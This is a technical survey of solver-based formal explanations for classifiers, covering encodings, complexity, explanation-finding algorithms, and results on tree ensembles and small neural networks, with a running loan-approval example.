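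In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding by Fischetti and Jo that splits each sum into a positive part $y$ and a negative part $s$. Their example is a layer with two inputs and two units:

$$y_1 - s_1 = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1$$
$$y_2 - s_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 1$$

All four parts must be at least zero. Each unit also has a switch $z$, which must be 0 or 1. If $z = 1$, then $y$ must be zero, and if $z = 0$, then $s$ must be zero. The outputs of the layer are $y_1$ and $y_2$.

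For the input (0, 1), the first sum is −2. Setting $z_1 = 0$ would force $s_1 = 0$ and $y_1 = -2$, which violates the constraints. So $z_1 = 1$, $y_1 = 0$ and $s_1 = 2$. The second sum is 2, which forces $z_2 = 0$, $s_2 = 0$ and $y_2 = 2$. The only solution gives the output (0, 2), the same as the network's. Without the switches, $y_1 = 5$ and $s_1 = 7$ would also solve the first equation, and the encoding would allow outputs that the network never produces.

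Suppose that $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores of two classes and that both inputs range from 0 to 10. The second class wins on the input (0, 1). Fixing $x_1 = 0$ guarantees this result, because the first score is then always 0 and the second is at least 1. Fixing $x_2 = 1$ does not, because $x_1 = 5$ gives scores of 8 and 7. The input ranges are part of the encoding and affect which fixed inputs are sufficient. If $x_1$ could not exceed 3, fixing $x_2 = 1$ would also be sufficient.

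Interval arithmetic can prove, without a solver, that $x_1 = 0$ is sufficient. With $x_2$ between 0 and 10, the first sum lies between −11 and −1 and the second between 1 and 11, so the model must predict the second class. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, try this kind of calculation first and call a MILP solver only when the intervals are too wide to settle the question. Even then, the intervals can show that a unit's sum is always positive or always negative, so the unit doesn't need a switch. Removing switches helps because $n$ switches have $2^n$ possible settings. The combination cut explanation times by up to 89.26% in their experiments.

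Many networks end with a softmax layer, which turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. This calculation is not linear, so a MILP solver could not represent it exactly. The encoding can leave it out because the decision depends only on which class comes first, and a higher score always gives a higher probability. In the example, scores of 0 and 2 become probabilities of about 12% and 88%, so the second class comes first both before and after softmax.

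A guarantee about the model's confidence would have to account for the softmax. With two classes this is simple, because a probability of at least 90% means that one score exceeds the other by at least $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Curved functions inside the network are a bigger problem, because later layers depend on their exact values and not just on which is largest.

### Compiling the model once

The methods above query a solver again for every question. Knowledge compilation does most of the computation in advance by translating the whole model into a form that makes later questions easy to answer. For example, Shih and colleagues use decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge when the rest of the decision is the same. With a single pass through the diagram, a program can then check whether a set of facts is sufficient for the decision.

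The diagram may be too large to build. In the formula with 20 pairs, testing $p_1$, then $q_1$, then $p_2$ and so on gives a diagram with only 40 tests. If the diagram tests all the $p$s first, it needs about a million branches, one for almost every combination of the $p$s, because each combination determines which $q$s still matter. For some functions, the diagram is exponentially large in any order.

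Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, compile forests by a different route. Extra variables get in the way of their method, because a wrong setting of those variables can make the formula false even for an input that belongs to the class. They avoid them with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts the yes votes first. Comparing two votes produces "at least one is yes" and "both are yes", so the whole network consists of "or" and "and". For three trees, the second vote in the sorted list is

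$$(t_1 \wedge t_2) \vee (t_3 \wedge (t_1 \vee t_2))$$

which is true exactly when at least two trees vote yes. Replacing each $t$ with its tree's own formula gives a circuit that uses only the features.

They then convert the circuit into a form that lets a program list all the explanations of a decision, find every shortest way to flip it, and measure how many features must change before it flips. They acknowledge that solver-based methods can handle forests with more trees and that their own compilation takes more computation. Marques-Silva, who favours solvers, calls the limited size of the models a "major drawback" of compilation. Both are probably right about their own use cases, since compilation suits a lender with a modest model and thousands of questions about it, while a solver suits someone who needs a few explanations of a large model.

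### How hard it is to find one explanation

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as SAT. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. "Hard" in the table means that a polynomial-time method for the problem would also give one for SAT.

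| Model | One subset-minimal abductive explanation | A smallest abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Naive Bayes | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Decision list | Hard | At least as hard |
| Random forest | Hard | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^P$-hard) |
| ReLU neural network | Hard | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^P$-hard) |

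The worst possible input is easy to find for a monotonic classifier, in which raising a feature never lowers the result. Suppose such a classifier computes a grade from marks of 0 to 10 for a quiz, an exam, homework and a project. To test whether the exam and project marks guarantee the grade, a program only has to keep those two marks fixed and try 0 for both the quiz and homework, then 10 for both. If the grade is the same each time, it is the same for all quiz and homework marks in between.

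A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so each feature contributes separately to a score. The worst value of each free feature can therefore be found separately. Fixing first the features that could shift the score furthest against the prediction if left free gives a smallest explanation.

Random forests have no such shortcut, because they can encode a SAT problem. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* proves this with a construction that also works for the loan rule. Approval requires three conditions: income, either history or collateral, and either history or low debt. The forest has one tree for each condition and two trees that always vote to refuse. Approval needs three of the five votes, so the forest approves exactly when all three conditions hold. Any set of clauses can be turned into a forest this way, so a fast method for deciding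 whether a forest ever approves anyone would also solve SAT quickly.

Izza and Marques-Silva use a similar construction to show that even checking a proposed explanation of a forest's decision is hard. The check must show that the proposed set of features has no counterexample and that removing any one feature allows a counterexample.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) confirms that abductive explanations are easy to compute for decision trees but hard for decision lists, the chains of "if, else if" rules that people often consider easy to read. The difficulty also depends on the kind of explanation. In a tree, a program can find a smallest contrastive explanation in polynomial time by counting how many of the applicant's facts would have to change to follow each path to the other decision, and picking the path with the fewest changes. A smallest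 abductive explanation has to block every such path. For the approved applicant, this means finding a smallest set that contains at least one fact from each of {income}, {history, collateral} and {history, low debt}. This is the smallest hitting set problem, which is NP-hard and also arises for monotonic classifiers.

To find a smallest explanation for a forest or network, a program has to search through the possible sets, and checking whether each one is sufficient is itself hard. This puts the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^P$. If a SAT solver could solve every instance instantly, a subset-minimal explanation would be easy to find, but finding a smallest one might still take exponentially many calls to the solver.

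*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that the difficulty of checking a proposed counterfactual explanation also varies widely by kind. When the model is a logical formula, checking some kinds takes time proportional to the number of features, while checking others is as hard as proving that a SAT problem has no solution.

### What hardness predicts in practice

A hardness result implies that no explainer will be fast on every forest unless SAT can be solved in polynomial time. It doesn't predict how long a particular trained forest will take to explain. Marques-Silva compares this with the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case but rarely does in practice.

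Ordyniak and colleagues study what makes explanations hard to compute in the worst case. For tree ensembles, the number of trees matters most, and the problem remains hard even if every tree is small. If the number of trees is fixed, a subset-minimal explanation can be computed in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. Checking every combination of one leaf from each tree illustrates why. Five trees with 20 leaves each have 3.2 million combinations, which is manageable, but 100 such trees have about $10^{130}$.

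Izza and Marques-Silva nevertheless explained forests of sizes common in practice, usually in a fraction of a second. Their method was on average more than ten times faster than Anchors, a heuristic explainer that doesn't prove its explanations correct. SAT solvers avoid checking most of the combinations by learning from contradictions. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the part that caused it and adds a clause that rules out every other assignment containing that part.

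According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, solvers can explain decision lists and forests efficiently even though the problem is computationally hard, but they cannot do the same for large neural networks. A developer therefore cannot use the table to predict which hard models a solver will handle, and has to try the solver on the trained model to find out. The table does show when a deadline is safe. A lender that must explain every refusal within a minute can rely on a decision tree, but with a forest it needs a plan for the case where the solver runs out of time.

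### Explanations that hold only most of the time

The precision of an explanation is the share of inputs matching it that receive the same decision. An abductive explanation guarantees the decision, so its precision is 1. Accepting a lower precision, such as 0.95, could give shorter explanations, but it can also make them harder to find. Even for a decision tree, finding a subset-minimal explanation with a precision below 1 is NP-hard, according to an earlier result cited in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026).

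Adding a fact to an explanation can lower its precision. For example, the lender refuses an applicant who has a good history but no income. Of the 16 possible applicants, the lender refuses 11, so an explanation with no facts has a precision of 69%. Adding the good history leaves eight applicants, of whom the lender refuses four, so the precision falls to 50%. Because a smaller set of facts is not always less precise, a program that removes facts one at a time may stop too early.

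Bassan and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise for global explanations, which describe the model as a whole. They average the precision over all inputs, using each input's own values for the chosen features. With no features fixed, the average for the loan rule is 57%. Fixing history raises it to 64%, even though it lowers the precision for the refused applicant. They show that adding a feature never reduces this average, so removing features one at a time leads to a subset-minimal set.

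If the averages come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that computes decisions in polynomial time, including neural networks. Explaining a single decision on the same data remains NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles. The easier result helps a developer see which features a network relies on overall, but it is little help to a refused applicant, because a feature that matters little on average may have been decisive in their case, and an average over a dataset may not hold for inputs outside it.

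## Computing one explanation and listing the others

A solver can check whether a given set of facts guarantees a decision, but a program still has to choose which sets to check. Twenty features have about a million subsets. Finding one abductive explanation, however, takes only about one check per feature.

### One explanation by deletion

The deletion algorithm begins with every feature fixed at the applicant's own value, which guarantees the decision. It then frees the features one at a time. After each one, it uses the solver to search for a counterexample, an input that matches all the features still fixed but gets a different decision. If the solver finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again, and if the solver proves that none exists, the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

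Here is a run on the loan example, for the applicant with an income, a good history, collateral and low debt:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Counterexample | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | history, collateral, low debt | no income | income goes back |
| history | income, collateral, low debt | none | history stays free |
| collateral | income, low debt | no history, no collateral | collateral goes back |
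| low debt | income, collateral | no history, high debt | low debt goes back |

The result is {income, collateral, low debt}. In the reverse order, the algorithm frees low debt and then collateral, and the solver finds no counterexample either time because income and history still guarantee approval. Freeing either history or income would then allow a refusal, so the algorithm keeps both and returns {income, history}. Both explanations are correct, but neither run shows that the other exists.

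The algorithm never has to retest a feature it has put back, even though it frees other features afterwards. In the first run, it puts income back while history is still fixed, and then frees history. If income had become unnecessary by the end, collateral and low debt alone would guarantee approval. History, collateral and low debt would then guarantee it too, because adding facts to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. But the first check showed that those three facts do not guarantee approval.

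Running the same procedure in reverse produces a contrastive explanation. The program starts with every feature free and tries fixing each one in turn, keeping it fixed only if a counterexample remains. With income fixed, a refusal is still possible, so income stays fixed. Fixing history as well would guarantee approval, so history stays free. Collateral can be fixed because a refusal is still possible, but fixing low debt too would guarantee approval, so low debt stays free. The free features, history and low debt, are a contrastive explanation.

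### A smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm can return three facts when two would be enough. A set of facts is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, so a program can find a smallest explanation by collecting contrastive explanations one at a time. In each round, it picks a smallest set that hits all those found so far and uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the program uses the counterexample to find another contrastive explanation.

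| Round | Smallest hitting set so far | Counterexample | New contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty set | no history, no collateral | {history, collateral} |
| 2 | {collateral} | no income | {income} |
| 3 | {income, collateral} | no history, high debt | {history, low debt} |
| 4 | {income, history} | none | |

The program stops at {income, history}. No smaller set is sufficient, because a sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each of the three contrastive explanations in the table, and no single feature appears in all three. The program can stop early in larger problems for the same reason. It needs only enough contrastive explanations to rule out every smaller set, and these may be a small part of the full list.

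The version of this method in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 paper records every feature on which the counterexample differs from the applicant. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) first reduces that set to a contrastive explanation, as in the table. Both versions give correct answers, but the reduction makes each round more informative. Without it, a first counterexample with none of the four advantages would show only that the explanation needs at least one of the four facts.

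As the complexity results suggest, this loop can take exponentially many rounds. Finding a smallest contrastive explanation does not require the loop, because the program can use an optimising solver to find the counterexample that changes the fewest features. If the model has more than two classes, the program can run the solver once for each rival class and keep the counterexample with the fewest changes.

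### Listing every explanation

A lender that wants to show that age played no part in a refusal needs to know all the explanations, not just one. The usual method is MARCO, an algorithm that keeps track of which sets of features it has ruled out. It picks one of the remaining sets and uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient. If so, deletion shrinks it to an abductive explanation. If not, the algorithm adds features for as long as the set remains insufficient, and the features left out at the end form a contrastive explanation. Either way, the new explanation rules out many other sets.

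| Round | Set tested | Explanation found | Sets ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four features | abductive: {income, collateral, low debt} | all that contain these three |
| 2 | {history, collateral, low debt} | contrastive: {income} | all without income |
| 3 | {income, history, collateral} | abductive: {income, history} | all that contain these two |
| 4 | {income, collateral} | contrastive: {history, low debt} | all with neither history nor low debt |
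| 5 | {income, low debt} | contrastive: {history, collateral} | all with neither history nor collateral |

After five rounds, the program has ruled out all 16 sets, so the list of two abductive and three contrastive explanations is complete. A second SAT solver keeps track of which sets remain. Each explanation becomes a clause, such as "leave out income or history", and any solution to the clauses is a set still to be tested.

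Every round of MARCO produces a new explanation, so it is quick when there are few explanations in total. But one kind can be rare while the other is very common. For example, when all 40 conditions hold in the 20-pair formula from the discussion of encodings, there are only 20 abductive explanations, one for each pair. A contrastive explanation has to break every pair, and there are $2^{20}$ ways to do that. MARCO might find all 20 abductive explanations in the first 20 rounds, but it would need over a million more rounds to establish that there are no others.

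If the listing stops early, the explanations already found are still correct, which is enough for someone who wants a few alternatives. However, a partial list does not prove that age is irrelevant. To answer only that question, Marques-Silva recommends abstraction refinement, which starts from a simplified version of the problem and adds detail only where the simplified answer is wrong. On random forests, this was orders of magnitude faster than encoding the whole question at once.

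### Explanations as contradictions

Before these algorithms were used to explain models, researchers developed them to find out why a set of constraints has no solution, for example when no timetable satisfies all of a school's requirements. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of constraints that has no solution, but would have one if any single constraint were removed. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, where removing only some of them would not be enough.

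To turn an explanation into a problem of this kind, a program divides the constraints into two groups. The hard constraints, which must hold, are the encoding of the model and the statement that the decision is different. The soft constraints, which the solver may drop, fix each feature at its value. For the approved applicant, the hard constraints are the five clauses of the lender's rule and "refuse", and the soft ones are income, history, collateral and low debt. These constraints cannot all hold, because the model approves this applicant.

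An abductive explanation is a minimal group of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones, also called a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS). {income, history} is one, because nobody with that income and history can be refused. A contrastive explanation is a minimal group of soft constraints whose removal makes a refusal possible. Deletion is the simplest way to extract a MUS, and MARCO can list them. The method for finding smallest explanations adapts one for finding a smallest MUS.

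Developers can therefore use existing software. For forests that decide by majority vote, Izza and colleagues took their contrastive explanations directly from an MCS algorithm in PySAT, a public toolkit. Solvers can also report an unsatisfiable core, the constraints that a particular proof used. A proof that the applicant's four facts guarantee approval might use only income and history. The program can then free collateral and low debt without a separate check for each.

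QuickXplain, a well-known alternative to deletion, tests groups of features together instead of one at a time. Izza and colleagues tried it on their tree ensembles and found no benefit, so they went back to plain deletion.

### Results on tree ensembles

Much of the progress on hard-to-explain models has been on tree ensembles. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022) compared how long the deletion algorithm took with two kinds of solver. They used boosted trees trained on 21 public datasets, with 50 trees per class, and explained up to 200 cases from each dataset.

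In one example, six small trees sort iris flowers into three species. For one flower, the model gives the species setosa the highest score, 0.72. To test whether a petal length of 1.4 cm is enough by itself to guarantee this prediction, a MaxSAT solver looks for the highest scores that the other two species could reach with that length fixed. These are 0.64 and −0.42, and setosa's score cannot change, so petal length alone is an abductive explanation. The solver doesn't always need the exact maximum. It can stop as soon as it proves that another species cannot match setosa's score, or finds a case where one does.

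The MaxSAT version took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average and never more than 42. The older SMT version averaged 16.7 seconds and once took nearly 25 minutes. MaxSAT's advantage came on the harder models, and on a small thyroid dataset it was faster in only 20% of cases. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) later ran the same boosted trees on a newer laptop, with an average time of 1.5 seconds and a median of 0.27. The explanations had nine features on average, in datasets that averaged 27.

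Izza and colleagues extended the work to 31 datasets and to random forests. Their majority-vote forests have 100 trees with a maximum depth of three to six levels, and the largest encoding has about 45,000 variables and 89,000 clauses. The table gives average lengths and times for six of these forests, measured on a dual-core laptop. The abductive results come from the 2021 paper by Izza and Marques-Silva, and the contrastive ones are new.

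| Dataset | Features | Classes | Accuracy | Abductive: features | Abductive: seconds | Contrastive: features | Contrastive: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris (flowers) | 4 | 3 | 93% | 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| heart-c (heart disease) | 13 | 2 | 85% | 6.0 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| vowel (speech) | 13 | 11 | 90% | 8.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 | 0.87 |
| spambase (email) | 57 | 2 | 92% | 18.2 | 0.11 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
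| sonar (echoes) | 60 | 2 | 88% | 36.0 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| karhunen (digits) | 64 | 10 | 91% | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 0.87 |

Abductive explanations took more than a second on average for only two of the 31 datasets, vowel and karhunen. Both have ten or more classes, and the solver has to rule out every rival class. For forests of this size, the length of an explanation is now a bigger obstacle than the time needed to compute it. Few people could use a list of 36 sonar readings, even if it took only a tenth of a second to compute. Contrastive explanations are much shorter, and asking for a smallest one shortens them further. In majority-vote forests, this reduced the average length from 3 features to 1.8 and raised the computation time from 0.3 to 1.6 seconds. It made less difference in boosted trees, because 83% of the contrastive explanations were already as small as possible.

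Forests with weighted votes take longer to explain. Computing a contrastive explanation took 3.5 seconds on average, and a smallest one took 18 seconds. MaxSAT again scaled better than SMT on these forests and on boosted trees, and SMT sometimes ran out of time. Part of the gain came from reusing information from the solver's earlier checks, which made computing abductive explanations for boosted trees 2.6 times faster on average.

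Izza and colleagues recommend the method for trees up to six levels deep, with up to 100 trees per class. The encoding grows exponentially with depth and becomes unmanageable at about eight to ten levels. They call this range the standard configuration for most tree-learning software, which is only partly right. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, limits depth to six by default, but random forests in scikit-learn, which is just as popular, have no depth limit unless the developer sets one. Scikit-learn also averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes, so Izza and colleagues had to modify it to train their majority-vote forests. A developer who has already deployed a standard forest may therefore have to retrain it before these results apply. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), writing about rule ensembles, name the limited scalability of automated reasoning as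 the downside of formal explanations.

The same encodings can be used to check whether a protected attribute ever affects a decision, which no single explanation can settle. Izza and colleagues join two copies of a forest and use the solver to search for two people who differ only in an attribute such as race or gender but receive different decisions. The solver found such a pair for a forest trained on the Ricci dataset, which concerns public-sector employment, even though the forest was right on 100% of its test cases. A forest for German credit data was right on only 70%, but the solver proved that no such pair exists for age and gender. Each check took less than half a second.

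The credit result covers every possible applicant, although other features could still act as proxies for age or gender. The Ricci result is harder to interpret because the pair the solver found may not resemble real people.

### Contrastive explanations and counterfactuals

A contrastive explanation omits which features have to stay the same, as well as the new values of those that change. In the earlier example, the lender refused an applicant with a stable income and low debt because of a poor history and no collateral. Since {collateral} is a contrastive explanation, the applicant might borrow money to buy a car and offer the car as collateral. The lender would then refuse again because of the new debt.

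Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva propose a "conjunctive counterfactual explanation" that fills both gaps. It consists of the features to change, their new values, and a set of features that must keep their present values. Together these guarantee the new decision, whatever the remaining features are. The applicant has two:

- With collateral, and with income and low debt unchanged, the model approves, whatever the credit history.
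- With a good history, and with income unchanged, the model approves, whatever the collateral and debt.

Computing one explanation takes two runs of deletion. The first finds a contrastive explanation, such as {collateral}, along with a counterexample, here the same applicant with collateral added. The second finds an abductive explanation of the counterexample's approval. It doesn't need to test collateral, because the counterexample provably always has an abductive explanation that includes every changed feature. It tests the other three features and keeps income and low debt, which the applicant must not change.

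If income is recorded as an amount of money, the counterexample also gives a specific figure. Suppose the model refuses an applicant who earns €30,000, and the solver's counterexample has an income of €45,000. The applicant learns that €45,000 would be enough, although a smaller rise might also be. An additional optimisation step can search for the smallest change. The guarantee covers €45,000 but not necessarily every higher income. With tree ensembles, it extends to all incomes between the neighbouring thresholds on either side of €45,000, because the trees treat them alike.

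The philosophers Stalnaker and Lewis give a more demanding account of counterfactuals, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where A is true. For a classifier, the closest worlds can be the inputs that change the decision by altering the fewest features. Listing all these inputs for the 21 boosted-tree models hit a five-minute limit for 428 of 3,755 predictions, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 entries. The conjunctive version finished every time, in 2.1 seconds on average. It changed two features on average and required about eight others to stay the same, and 58% of all features were free to vary.

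Most existing tools return a single altered input instead. DiCE, one of the best known, took only 0.5 seconds on the same models and changed 2.3 features on average. When the researchers ran the models on its answers, nearly all were real counterexamples. But a single input doesn't show what happens if the applicant's other circumstances change before the next application, as they often will. The conjunctive explanation covers such changes, as long as the lender still uses the same model.

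### Asking for explanations in a query language

So far, each kind of explanation has needed its own algorithm. Databases avoid this problem with query languages such as SQL, in which users describe the records they want and leave the search to the software. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, design a similar language, ExplAIner, for models with yes/no features and two possible decisions.

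Its basic objects are partial instances, in which some features have values and others are blank. The statement $y \subseteq x$ means that $x$ agrees with $y$ wherever $y$ has a value. $\text{AllPos}(y)$ means that the model says yes however someone fills in the blanks, and $\text{AllNeg}(y)$ is the same for no. For an approved applicant $x$, a sufficient set is then any $y$ that satisfies

$$y \subseteq x \wedge \text{AllPos}(y)$$

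A further condition that no smaller part of $y$ also satisfies this formula makes $y$ an abductive explanation.

FOIL, an earlier language by some of the same researchers, could already express this. However, they prove that no FOIL formula can define a smallest abductive explanation, even for decision trees. Under standard assumptions, some FOIL queries about decision trees also can't be answered with any polynomial number of SAT calls. ExplAIner adds a relation that compares how many features two partial instances fill in, which makes "smallest" expressible. It also restricts how formulas can be combined, so that a fixed number of SAT calls is enough for any given query.

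The language covers relevant and necessary features, contrastive explanations, and questions about distance, such as how much could change without affecting the decision. The approved applicant in the loan example could lose two advantages, collateral and low debt, and still get the loan, but could not lose three. A companion language, Opt-FOIL, computes explanations and lets users define what makes one explanation better than another. A lender could ask for the smallest sufficient set that leaves out age without needing an algorithm designed for that request. Computing the answer takes a polynomial number of SAT calls.

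These guarantees require checking AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time. Decision trees and certain compiled circuits allow this, but no polynomial-time method is known for random forests or neural networks. A lender with a random forest would have to compile it into such a circuit first or do without the bound on solver calls.

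## Explaining neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues first tried their solver-based method on neural networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units, trained on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features. Every network was at least 92% accurate. With a MILP solver, computing an abductive explanation took under a second on average, and the explanations kept 60.5% of the features. Their sizes varied widely. In a dataset of Australian credit applications, one feature out of 14 was enough to guarantee some decisions, while others needed all 14.

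Smallest explanations were harder to find. On three of the datasets, including the credit one, the program could not find them for every case within half an hour. On the other nine, the smallest explanations kept 52.6% of the features, compared with about 58% for subset-minimal explanations of the same data, so the extra computation made explanations only slightly smaller.

For one Republican in the congressional voting dataset, the Bayesian network's shortest explanations contained nine votes, while four separately trained neural networks had explanations of three to five votes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but the lengths alone don't establish this. An explanation of three votes fixes the classification of 8,192 possible voting records, compared with 128 for an explanation of nine. The shorter explanation therefore shows that the network gives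 more records the same classification, which may or may not be right.

Images were much harder to explain. MNIST is a public collection of handwritten digits, and each 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features. For networks that only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3, an explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and kept 64% of the pixels on average. No solver found a smallest explanation within an hour.

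The unrestricted problem has become somewhat easier since then. Gomes and colleagues explained predictions on 20 MNIST images by a network that distinguishes all ten digits and has six layers of eight units. The original method took about 460 seconds per image, and theirs took about 126. But on a network with four layers of eight units, their method was slower than the original. The largest networks they tried had eight layers or 16 units per layer.

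### Why the pixels looked meaningless

The first explanations for a handwritten 3 consisted mostly of pixels from the lower part of the image, rather than tracing the digit's strokes. The deletion algorithm started at the top left corner and worked down row by row. Near the top, it could free almost every pixel because the hundreds still fixed below were enough to secure the decision. By the time it reached the bottom, few other pixels were fixed, so it had to keep those that remained. Ignatiev and colleagues got different, equally correct explanations by first freeing the pixels far from the centre, or the dark ones.

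Even with a better order, the explanation does not show the outline of a 1. The strokes of a 1 often lie inside the area that a 3 would cover, so white pixels there fit both digits. To rule out a 3, the explanation has to fix enough of the dark background where the 3's other strokes would be.

The guarantee also covers every possible image, including ones nobody would write. If 300 pixels are free, the solver may fill them with any pattern of black, white and grey that pushes the network towards the other digit. The explanation must fix many pixels to rule out all such patterns.

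### A guarantee within a distance

Most later work on networks therefore uses a weaker guarantee. A distance-restricted explanation guarantees the decision only for inputs close to the instance. In the earlier notation, a set $X$ is sufficient within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \Big(\max_i |x_i - v_i| \leq \varepsilon\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

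The explanation is again a sufficient set of features that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.05 means that all the free pixels can become lighter or darker at the same time, each by any amount up to 0.05.

The two-input network from the discussion of encodings shows how the choice of distance changes the answer. Its inputs range from 0 to 10. It assigns an input to the first class only if $x_1 > 2x_2 + 2$, so it assigns (0, 1) to the second class.

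| Distance | Explanations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | $x_1$ reaches at most 1, and the first class needs more than 2 |
| 3 | {$x_1$} and {$x_2$} | the input (3, 0) gets the first class, but fixing either feature prevents this |
| 10 | {$x_1$} | with $x_2$ fixed at 1, any $x_1$ above 4 gives the first class |

The user has to choose the distance, and often no value is obviously right. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) illustrate this in *VERIX* with one handwritten 0. As they reduced the distance from 100% to 10% and then 5%, more pixels dropped out of the explanation, and the remaining ones began to show the shape of the 0. At 1% the explanation was empty, because no change that small could alter the decision. They suggest showing users a map of the pixels that drop out at each distance, so that users can pick a value themselves.

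The weaker guarantee of distance-restricted explanations is most limiting in cases like lending. An applicant can hold a lender to the rule "We refuse everyone who has a poor credit history and no collateral." A distance-restricted version of that rule covers only people whose other details are almost the same as the applicant's. It also cannot show that a feature is irrelevant. If age may vary by only five years, an explanation that omits age does not prove that the lender would treat a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old alike. If yes/no features are coded as 0 and 1, any distance below 1 keeps them from changing, so they never appear in the explanation, however much they affect the decision.

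The restriction to nearby inputs lets researchers use software developed for work on adversarial robustness. An adversarial example is an input with a change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network change its decision. A network is robust at an input if no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Researchers have spent years building verifiers that test for robustness, and they compare these tools in annual competitions. Checking whether $X$ is sufficient within a distance is the same test, except that the features in $X$ are held fixed.

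### VeriX and VeriX+

Wu and colleagues' VeriX system runs the deletion algorithm with a verifier called Marabou. It first blanks or inverts each pixel separately and measures how far the network's confidence falls, then frees pixels in order from least to most sensitive. On MNIST, with a distance of 5%, the explanations kept 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took about three minutes each, while a random order kept 294 pixels. The gain was smaller on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. With a distance of 0.5%, VeriX kept 357 pixels and took 14 minutes, while a random order kept 384.

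The traffic sign explanations were easier to recognise than those from the first experiments, and often covered the arrow or the number on the sign. The digit explanations still contained a lot of dark background. For one handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues separately marked the pixels that ruled out an 8, a 5 and a 2.

They also explained a network that uses a camera on the wing to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre of a taxiway. The output is a number, so the guarantee is that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. The explanations included the painted centre line, and sometimes an empty patch of tarmac where the line would have been if the aircraft had been elsewhere.

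These explanations are minimal only if the verifier resolves every query. When a query times out, after five minutes in these experiments, VeriX keeps the pixel. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain unnecessary pixels. Wu and colleagues measured this effect by replacing Marabou with a faster method that only computes bounds and often cannot resolve a query. The MNIST explanations grew from 181 pixels to 331, and the time fell from 175 seconds to 106.

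*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves both the order and the search. Its system, VeriX+, lets each pixel vary by the chosen distance and uses bound propagation to calculate how low the predicted class's score could fall. It first frees the pixels that could lower the score least. Unlike an order based on blanking pixels, this one takes account of the distance.

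VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches. Suppose it tests eight pixels in order and only the last two are needed. The verifier first proves that pixels 1 to 4 can vary together, then fails to prove that 5 to 8 can vary too. VeriX+ splits the second batch, proves that 5 and 6 can vary too, fails on 7 and 8 together, and then tests those two separately. This takes six queries instead of eight, and the reduction is larger when long runs of pixels are irrelevant. The result is the same as testing the pixels one at a time in that order. Within each query, VeriX+ checks the most likely rival classes first, because a counterexample usually belongs to one of them.

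The table compares the two systems on the same networks, with a distance of 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes. Its images and the traffic sign images have 1,024 pixels each.

| Images | Type of network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
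| MNIST | convolutional | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| GTSRB | fully connected | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| GTSRB | convolutional | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

These averages exclude images on which the network is robust, because their explanations are empty. The networks are still small. The fully connected ones for MNIST and GTSRB have two hidden layers of ten units, and the MNIST network is about 94% accurate.

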